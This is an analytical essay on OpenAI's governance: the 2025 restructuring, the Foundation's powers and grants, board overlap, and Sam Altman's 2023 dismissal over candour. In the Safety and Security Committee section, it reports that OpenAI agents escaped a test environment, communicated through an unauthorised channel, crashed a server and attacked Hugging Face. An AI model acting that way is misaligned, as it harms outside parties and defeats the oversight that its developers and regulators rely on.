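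The charity's own activities shrank sharply. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million.

At least one director, Holden Karnofsky, thought the nonprofit was getting too little for what it handed over. OpenAI disputes that he voted against the plan and maintains that he abstained. The difference matters because a recorded vote against the plan would have alerted regulators to a disagreement about price. Whether he was right depends mainly on how much the nonprofit's claim to returns above the caps was worth.

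### The arithmetic of the profit cap

The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on a stake of $10 million. If that stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion, but if it earned $600 million, the investor would keep it all.

With a fixed 26% share of the same returns, the nonprofit would have received $156 million of the $600 million and $1.3 billion of the $5 billion. The fixed share and the cap pay the nonprofit the same amount when the stake earns about $1.35 billion, or 135 times the original investment. The nonprofit receives more from the fixed share below that point and more from the cap above it.

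The same reasoning applies to the whole company. The next table uses a combined cap of $250 billion, the lower limit that OpenAI's representative gave in Musk's lawsuit, and leaves out the nonprofit's small ordinary stake.

| Total returns over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a fixed 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
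| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

These are returns that investors actually receive, not a valuation. OpenAI still loses money, and its $1.25 trillion valuation reflects what investors hope it will earn. Few companies have returned $338 billion to their owners, so for an ordinary business the fixed share would almost always have been the better deal. The cap was valuable to the public only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which is roughly what its founders expected to happen if it built AGI.

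The total of the caps was also growing. Every new investor added a claim that ranked ahead of the nonprofit's. *The OpenAI Files*, citing The Economist, reported that OpenAI had changed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. If the caps had reached $1 trillion in total, OpenAI's total returns would have had to exceed about $1.35 trillion before the nonprofit received more under the caps than with a 26% stake. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected later investors to have multiples below 100, but it never published them. Without those figures, nobody outside the company and its advisers can say how much the nonprofit gave up in 2025.

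### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business and that the nonprofit should become a separate charity, with its own staff and projects in health care, education and science. Press reports the following month valued the shares the nonprofit would get at about $30 billion. That was about 19% of OpenAI at the $157 billion valuation from its last funding round, or 9% at the $340 billion it was reportedly negotiating for the next.

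In its open letter, the Not For Private Gain coalition argued that OpenAI's nonprofit existed to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that control over how OpenAI develops AGI was central to that purpose. On this view, no sum of money could make up for losing that control. A charity that sold its only hospital could give away the proceeds, but it could no longer decide how the hospital treated its patients. The coalition concluded that removing the nonprofit's control would violate the duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

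Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, formed in response to the same plan. Its leaders included Orson Aguilar, head of the nonprofit LatinoProsperity. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its plans. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI later subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics as part of litigation over the restructuring.

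OpenAI answered the petition on 15 May. Ten days earlier, it had dropped the part of the plan that its critics most opposed, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the plan since October 2024. OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

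The May plan still replaced the profit caps with ordinary shares. OpenAI justified the change by saying that it needed to raise capital and that the nonprofit would grow richer along with the company. In September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

Not For Private Gain argued that the revised plan could leave the nonprofit in control in name only. It pointed out that directors of a PBC do not have to put its mission first unless its certificate of incorporation requires them to, whereas the capped-profit company's operating agreement did require this. The nonprofit would therefore be appointing directors legally free to trade the mission against profit. The attorneys general accepted this argument for decisions about safety and security, but not for the rest of the business.

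### The terms of October 2025

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in exchange for about 20 commitments from OpenAI, most of them the same in both states. Jennings published the Delaware commitments in a Statement of No Objection, and the California commitments are in the MoU.

The Foundation's power over the company comes from its Class N shares, which only it holds. As long as it keeps them, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors. Under the MoU with the California Attorney General, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares or take away Class N rights. It needs the same approval to issue most new shares that would carry a vote on directors.

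OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also dismiss directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the Foundation held 26% of the shares, a dismissal without its support would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, assuming one vote per share. Investors also cannot choose the replacements. The power is therefore hard to use, but it gives directors who favour the mission over profit a reason to worry about investors.

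The MoU lets the Foundation's board decide to give up the Class N shares, so the Foundation may not keep control forever. The board must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material reduction in Class N rights, but it does not need his permission. The notice period would give him time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and ask a judge to intervene. The agreement names the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes and can end only if both sides consent in writing.

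Members of the Foundation's strategy committee must also be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. Before 2025, the attorneys general could investigate OpenAI but had no standing arrangement for such meetings. However, their power over charities applies to the business only through the Foundation, which now decides much less about how the business runs.

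The Foundation also lost its special authority over AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032, and an independent panel will verify whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. The Foundation can still stop a release on safety grounds, but it can no longer withhold a model from Microsoft because it is AGI. Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss", but acknowledged that nonprofit governance of AGI would be hard to combine with a stock listing.

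### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

The Foundation's $130 billion stake was more than four times the one reportedly under discussion in January. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits under the old structure.

Jennings hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. Bonta's agreement is worded more cautiously and relies on a representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. The public cannot repeat the analysis because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that the nonprofit's old claim depended on. In the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely stressed that regulators had let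 the company "kill its profit caps", subject to some conditions.

OpenAI replaced part of that old claim with a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation gets them if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Based on the October 2025 valuation, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime. The further the price exceeds the target, the more shares the Foundation receives. Like the cap, the warrant pays out only after extraordinary success. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers.

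The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 lists rights to about $26.8 billion of OpenAI shares separately from its equity, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the warrant adds roughly a fifth to the value of the Foundation's shares, which is substantial but far from a claim on everything above a cap.

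Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation's directors a financial reason to favour speed over caution. As OpenAI describes it, the warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation gains nothing extra by reaching the target early. It still gains from fast growth, as any large shareholder does.

The Foundation is clearly better off than it would have been under the December 2024 plan. It is also better off than under the profit caps if OpenAI turns out to be a successful but ordinary technology company. But if OpenAI captures a large part of the wealth that AGI might create, the public is probably worse off without them.

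### Two boards with nearly the same members

In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make sure the mission and commercial success advanced together.

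The same people therefore have different duties on each board. If the company wants to lobby against a safety law that would reduce its revenue, the PBC's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests, unless the lobbying counts as a safety and security issue. If they got the balance badly wrong, the Foundation's board could replace them, but almost all of that board's members would have made the decision themselves.

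The MoU's main remedy is a yearly training course, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on the directors' duties to each board. A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. Even so, Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that most of the others had business ties or investments that could affect their judgement.

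In July 2026, OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. Both run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board only. The Foundation now has 11 directors, and all except Kolter and Christiano also serve on the PBC's board.

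The *OpenAI Report Card*, the campaign website that graded the company a year after the deal, calls this the bare minimum and suggests the appointment was a public relations move amid an uproar over safety. The timing is poor evidence for that, since OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only director within a year and still had about seven weeks left. Christiano's background also makes him more useful for overseeing safety than another executive would have been.

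OpenAI has certainly met Delaware's version of this commitment, which requires only two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's version requires "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the directors in office when OpenAI signed, one of them should have left the company's board, and a newcomer would not count. OpenAI's website described the promise in similar terms, as a Foundation director who would "transition" to that role. The *Report Card* nevertheless treats the condition as met. The difference is small, because moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people on both boards from nine to eight, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine.

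### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee holds the strongest power the nonprofit kept. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When its members or the PBC's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission. Most directors of commercial companies could not ignore shareholders' interests this way.

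The extent of this power is uncertain because the documents that define it are not public. The MoU refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and to a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Outsiders cannot consult either document to see whether a military contract, for example, counts as a security matter that needs the committee's approval.

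The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony in Musk's trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had delayed models on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

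Later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back an advanced model because its researchers had raised concerns, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). The report credits only the researchers, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the committee was also involved. It is reassuring that OpenAI listened to its staff, but this does not show that the nonprofit can overrule the company.

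The hardest test came in summer 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. It took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

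The MoU describes the committee's power as one to halt releases, and these models were still in testing. But the committee also oversees model development, so it could have demanded stricter rules for such tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident. In August, the company announced that it would update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The existing version dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

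The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired several people to run its grant programmes. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the coalition suggests, but it is still an odd description of the Foundation, whose committee has final authority over safety.

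The company must give the Foundation whatever staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The *Report Card* wrongly says that the MoU requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. But the Foundation's directors have the right to demand support, so if the committee lacks its own investigators, the directors have either not asked for them or not insisted.

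OpenAI may soon have to give its directors more information. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, an external auditor is to check their internal controls and a board committee is to evaluate the findings. If OpenAI makes the Safety and Security Committee responsible for evaluating the findings, the committee's members will have a source of information besides the company's managers.

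### The Foundation's wealth and what it gives away

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million in assets and ended it with about $167 billion, of which $140.2 billion was OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, about $1 for every $4,000 it held in December.

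That ratio understates the Foundation's generosity, because it received its shares only at the end of October. It also cannot spend shares in a private company directly. To raise cash, it has to sell some of them, borrow, or receive money from the company. If it sold ordinary shares, it would keep the power to appoint directors, which depends on the Class N shares.

The Foundation's spending in 2026 is a fairer test. In March it promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year on life sciences, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. It hired Jacob Trefethen, an experienced health grantmaker, to lead the work on diseases, and moved the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion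 in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

The Foundation has therefore already approved the full $1 billion it promised, which is many times what it gave in 2025 but less than 1% of its assets. It is not legally a private foundation. If it were, American law would require it to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's pace of giving is hard to reconcile with Altman's prediction that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the most important years are close, later grants would do less good. The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion in total without setting a date, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

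The charity's purpose includes more than making grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told WTOP News that it was equally important to ask whether OpenAI's product "is serving humanity as they envisioned". Tax filings show that the Foundation has become a serious donor, but they cannot establish whether the product meets that aim, and they contain almost nothing about how the Foundation oversees the company.

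The Foundation's share of the company has fallen from 26% in October 2025 to probably 21% or 22%, because OpenAI has sold new shares to investors. At the latest valuation, that share is worth between $260 billion and $275 billion. OpenAI has not published a current percentage, so this estimate is based on its announcements. In March 2026 OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion, when the whole company was worth $852 billion, which makes a little over 21%. Adjusting the original 26% for $122 billion of new shares gives about 22%. The November round, reported as either $11 billion or $15 billion, was too small to change this much. New shares for employees could make the percentage somewhat lower.

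The Foundation's stake is worth more despite dilution, because the company's value has risen by more than enough to offset the smaller percentage. Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it makes it slightly easier for other investors to remove them. If the Foundation holds 21% or 22%, a two-thirds vote would require about 85% of the remaining shares, compared with 90% in October 2025.

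### The critics' verdicts and the replies

The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It argues that nobody could realistically have expected nearly identical boards to put the mission ahead of profit.

In its September review, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found three potential breaches, concerning the priority of safety, the resources given to the nonprofit and the independence of directors. It rated protection for teenagers as partial and could not tell whether the required board committees existed. It left two commitments open because their deadlines had not passed. These were to appoint a second Foundation-only director, which OpenAI did soon afterwards, and to publish the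 company's first annual report on its progress towards the mission.

Even a hostile review therefore found no clear breach of the agreements. This is partly to OpenAI's credit and partly a result of how the attorneys general wrote the terms. It is easy to verify that OpenAI is still headquartered in San Francisco, but much harder to verify that its directors ignored profit when making a safety decision.

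OpenAI's general answer is the one Taylor gave when he announced the structure, that it remains "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the nonprofit was now probably the best-resourced in the world, with roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That doesn't answer Aguilar's question of whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Foundation's wealth shows that the public has a large financial interest in OpenAI, but not that its directors would stop Altman from doing something profitable and dangerous.

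The attorneys general have defended the deal and promised to enforce it. Bonta said that the concessions he obtained ensured OpenAI would make safety a priority and use charitable assets for their intended purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Jennings said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Neither had taken OpenAI to court over the agreements by the September review, though Bonta's office has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

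A stock listing would bring in many new shareholders with no commitment to the mission. The Foundation's rights under the MoU last as long as it holds its Class N shares, so a listing would not end them automatically. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contract, which the public has never seen, will survive. The registration document that OpenAI must publish before it lists should describe the rights attached to each class of shares.

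## Candour: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's greatest power over OpenAI's business is the power to dismiss the chief executive. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and had to reverse the decision within five days. The only reason the directors gave in public was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not accuse him of a crime, bad business decisions or taking risks with safety. Whether they were right depends on what a chief executive has to tell a board and whether Altman told them.

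### What a chief executive owes the board

Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about a company from the people they supervise. A chief executive must therefore answer their questions truthfully, such as whether a product passed its safety review. The chief executive must also volunteer some information, because directors cannot ask about an event they have never heard of. For example, if a business partner released a version of the product that skipped the review, the chief executive should tell the board without being asked.

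A chief executive can fail in this duty without lying, by repeating a mistake in good faith or by thinking a matter too small to mention. One such failure means little, but directors who keep finding errors and gaps in what they are told can no longer supervise the company, whatever the cause. Toner gave this as her reason in an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. She said the board's job was to make sure that the company did the right thing, and that the board was not getting the information it needed.

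Lack of candour is different from crime, poor judgement or disagreement about safety. A chief executive can be candid with the directors about a product released too early, or mislead them about a harmless one. Many people missed this distinction in November 2023. Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who also sat on Microsoft's board, phoned around to find out what Altman had done. He told Farrow and Marantz that he was looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and "just found nothing". An internal OpenAI memo from those days likewise ruled out "malfeasance". Neither contradicted the directors, who had alleged a lack of candour.

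### Wrong answers

Toner makes the most specific allegation. She says that at a meeting in December 2022 Altman wrongly assured the directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4's most controversial features. This is close to a pure test of candour, because Altman made a factual statement that a director checked against the paperwork. Farrow and Marantz print no reply from him on this point. Nothing published shows what he believed when he spoke, so he may have been careless rather than dishonest.

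Murati has now repeated under oath her complaint about what is evidently GPT-4 Turbo. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she testified in a video deposition played at Musk's trial in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When she was asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony makes it much harder to doubt that Altman made the claim about the lawyers, but she could offer only her opinion on whether he knew it was false.

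Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reported that Toner also accuses Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board. In October 2023 she had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Questioned by lawyers on 1 October 2025, Sutskever called the publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had a respectable reason for wanting her to leave, but the allegation is about what he said to bring it about. In March 2024 Altman did not admit to lying, but he apologised for a dispute with a former director that he could have handled "with more grace and care" (Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION*, 2024).

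### What the board had to find out for itself

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on the TED AI Show podcast (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In a slightly different account, she testified in her deposition that she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). Both accounts could be true if the news reached the directors by more than one route, and in both, management had not told the board in advance. She added that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal).

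Altman has a fair defence on this point. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, based on a type of model it had offered developers for months, and few people expected it to change the company. A chief executive does not need to tell the board about every small release. The episode probably looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Journalists cite it more often than the GPT-4 approvals, but it is weaker evidence.

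A more serious omission concerned India. As McCauley left the December 2022 meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach". Microsoft had begun offering Indian users an early ChatGPT before it finished a mandatory safety check, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "completely ignored". The lapse itself was Microsoft's, and the two reporters do not say when Altman learned of it. If he already knew, he did not tell the directors about it even while assuring them about safety checks.

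Toner says that Altman also failed to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name temporarily and that he had no personal financial interest in it. Even if he gained nothing, the board needed to know about his ownership because it had to decide which directors were independent. One board member also told Farrow and Marantz that, as far as the member understood, Altman pursued his chip venture in 2023 without the board's knowledge.

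The oddest omission was a private agreement, made around the time Altman became chief executive, that he would resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three confirm the agreement but describe it differently. Farrow and Marantz present it as a secret deal that gave Altman the title in exchange for his promise. Altman says he took the job only because the others asked him to. Brockman calls the promise informal and "purely altruistic", and says he and Sutskever objected to it. When the directors found out, they were alarmed that their chief executive had in effect appointed a second board over himself.

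Only the nonprofit's directors had the authority to decide who ran OpenAI, and they could not judge the pact without knowing about it, even if Altman's offer to resign on request does not suggest that he was clinging to power. The pact also proved useless, because it required Brockman and Sutskever to agree. By autumn 2023 Sutskever wanted Altman out but Brockman remained loyal to him, so Sutskever had to turn to the board.

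### The Sutskever memos

Farrow and Marantz describe about 70 pages of memos by Sutskever, whereas the lawyers at his deposition discussed a single memo of 52 pages. Sutskever confirmed that this memo was about Altman and that he had written a similar one criticising Brockman, which Musk's lawyers did not have. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the 70 pages include both memos, which would make the Brockman memo a little under 20 pages long.

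Sutskever sent the memos to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He testified that the directors had asked him for supporting screenshots after earlier discussions, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send the memo to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

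It is less clear how long Sutskever had been building his case. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, he told the trial in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not been feasible. He was waiting until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left the board in 2023. He did not act on impulse in November, and he may have collected examples long before anyone asked for them.

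The deposition exposed a serious weakness in the memos, which was that Sutskever had checked very little of what Murati told him. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from her. His claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour also came from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also relied on Murati's word when he wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman. He had not spoken to OpenAI's lawyer, Jason Kwon, about GPT-4 Turbo, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review after all or whether Altman had wanted it to.

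The memos named several people whom the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever knew of no attempt to speak to them. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and the directors should have treated it that way. He has some reason to be gentle with OpenAI, since he still owns a stake in the company and thinks it is probably paying his legal fees. But his answers are credible because they were specific and undermined his own work.

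The claims may be true despite their poor sourcing. Farrow and Marantz later found better support for the story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, from several Y Combinator founders and partners and from documents of the time. They report that Paul Graham, the incubator's co-founder, told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him, and Graham has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between the incubator and OpenAI. Sutskever also witnessed one episode in the memo himself. He testified that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

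Other witnesses at Musk's trial described the same habit. Murati was concerned that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture" in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty (Local News Matters). Toner said the directors had acted on a pattern and that there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026).

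Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. Molo suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, and Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported.

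### Five days in November

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when he joined a video call at about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November. Sutskever told him the board had dismissed him. Altman first asked how he could help, according to Karen Hao's account, as retold in an article on her book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026). Microsoft heard of the decision only moments before the public did. Brockman resigned that day, and Pachocki and two other researchers followed him.

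The directors then said almost nothing. Their lawyers had advised them to publish only the brief statement about candour, and a fuller one might have revealed that Murati, the new interim chief executive, was a source. Nadella later said he "couldn't get anything out of anybody".

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". His helpers included the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky, who passed criticism of the board to the journalist Kara Swisher, and the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane, who urged him to campaign on social media. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Altman maintains that he was at first ready to accept his dismissal and that others fought back on his behalf. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #16* that Farrow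 and Marantz describe events differently. By Altman's own account, his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

Within hours, Thrive suspended its purchase of employees' shares pending Altman's return. This gave employees who disliked the board's decision a financial reason not to wait for an explanation, because every day without Altman put at risk a sale that would have made many of them rich.

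Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Her answer was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, since the directors owed their loyalty to humanity and not to the company's survival, but it was a disastrous thing to say to the managers of a frightened workforce. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

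Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, both founders of Anthropic, joined a call, but they raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

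On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees announced that they were leaving. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, which removed most of the risk from resigning. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres it ran on, so a team that moved there could have continued much of its work.

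By Monday about 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Brockman's wife, Anna, had pleaded with Sutskever at the office to reconsider. He has since sworn that he acted because he believed OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and that he was not worried about losing his shares.

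The remaining directors were not legally required to give in. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote Sutskever. But Toner saw only two options, to undo the dismissal or to let the company fall apart. Altman demanded that the directors who had acted against him resign. In a text to Nadella, he proposed a board of Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor in charge of an investigation. The final agreement largely followed that plan, though Altman did not immediately regain his board seat.

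According to California Insider, Altman later said on a podcast that although the board had the legal power to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure. In court he clarified that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally accurate, but it does not resolve the practical problem he had described.

### Which pressures the directors could have foreseen

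| Pressure | Could the directors have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Anger at the lack of an explanation | Yes. It followed from their own decision to say so little. |
| The suspended share sale | Largely. The sale was close to completion, and any buyer would reconsider after losing the chief executive. They could not know that Thrive would make his return a condition. |
| Microsoft's job offer | Partly. A company with $13 billion at stake was bound to protect it, but an offer to hire a partner's entire staff is very unusual. |
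| The employees' letter | Partly. Many employees had money at stake and admired Altman, but near-unanimity was hard to predict. |
| Sutskever's reversal | Hardly. He had recommended the dismissal himself. |

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgement, as many of them hoped to sell shares within days or weeks. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Sue Yoon, a former director, told Farrow and Marantz more bluntly that the directors were like a junior team.

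The directors had some reason to keep their plan secret, since they believed Altman would stop them if he found out. His return suggests they were right to fear this. But once they had dismissed him, secrecy no longer protected them. They could have prepared an account of the GPT-4 approvals based on Toner's own enquiries, which would not have exposed Murati. They could also have briefed Nadella properly in the first hour. Neither step would have guaranteed success, but employees would have had something to weigh against the money they stood to lose.

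### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. Two people told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had resisted because even the existence of an investigation might make him look guilty. Altman denies this. He eventually agreed to a "review" of "recent events".

Taylor and Summers insisted on controlling the investigation, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom. Both men had joined the board after close conversations with Altman. McCauley testified that when the board had considered Taylor for a seat earlier, she had worried that he was too deferential to Altman. But Sutskever said under oath that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

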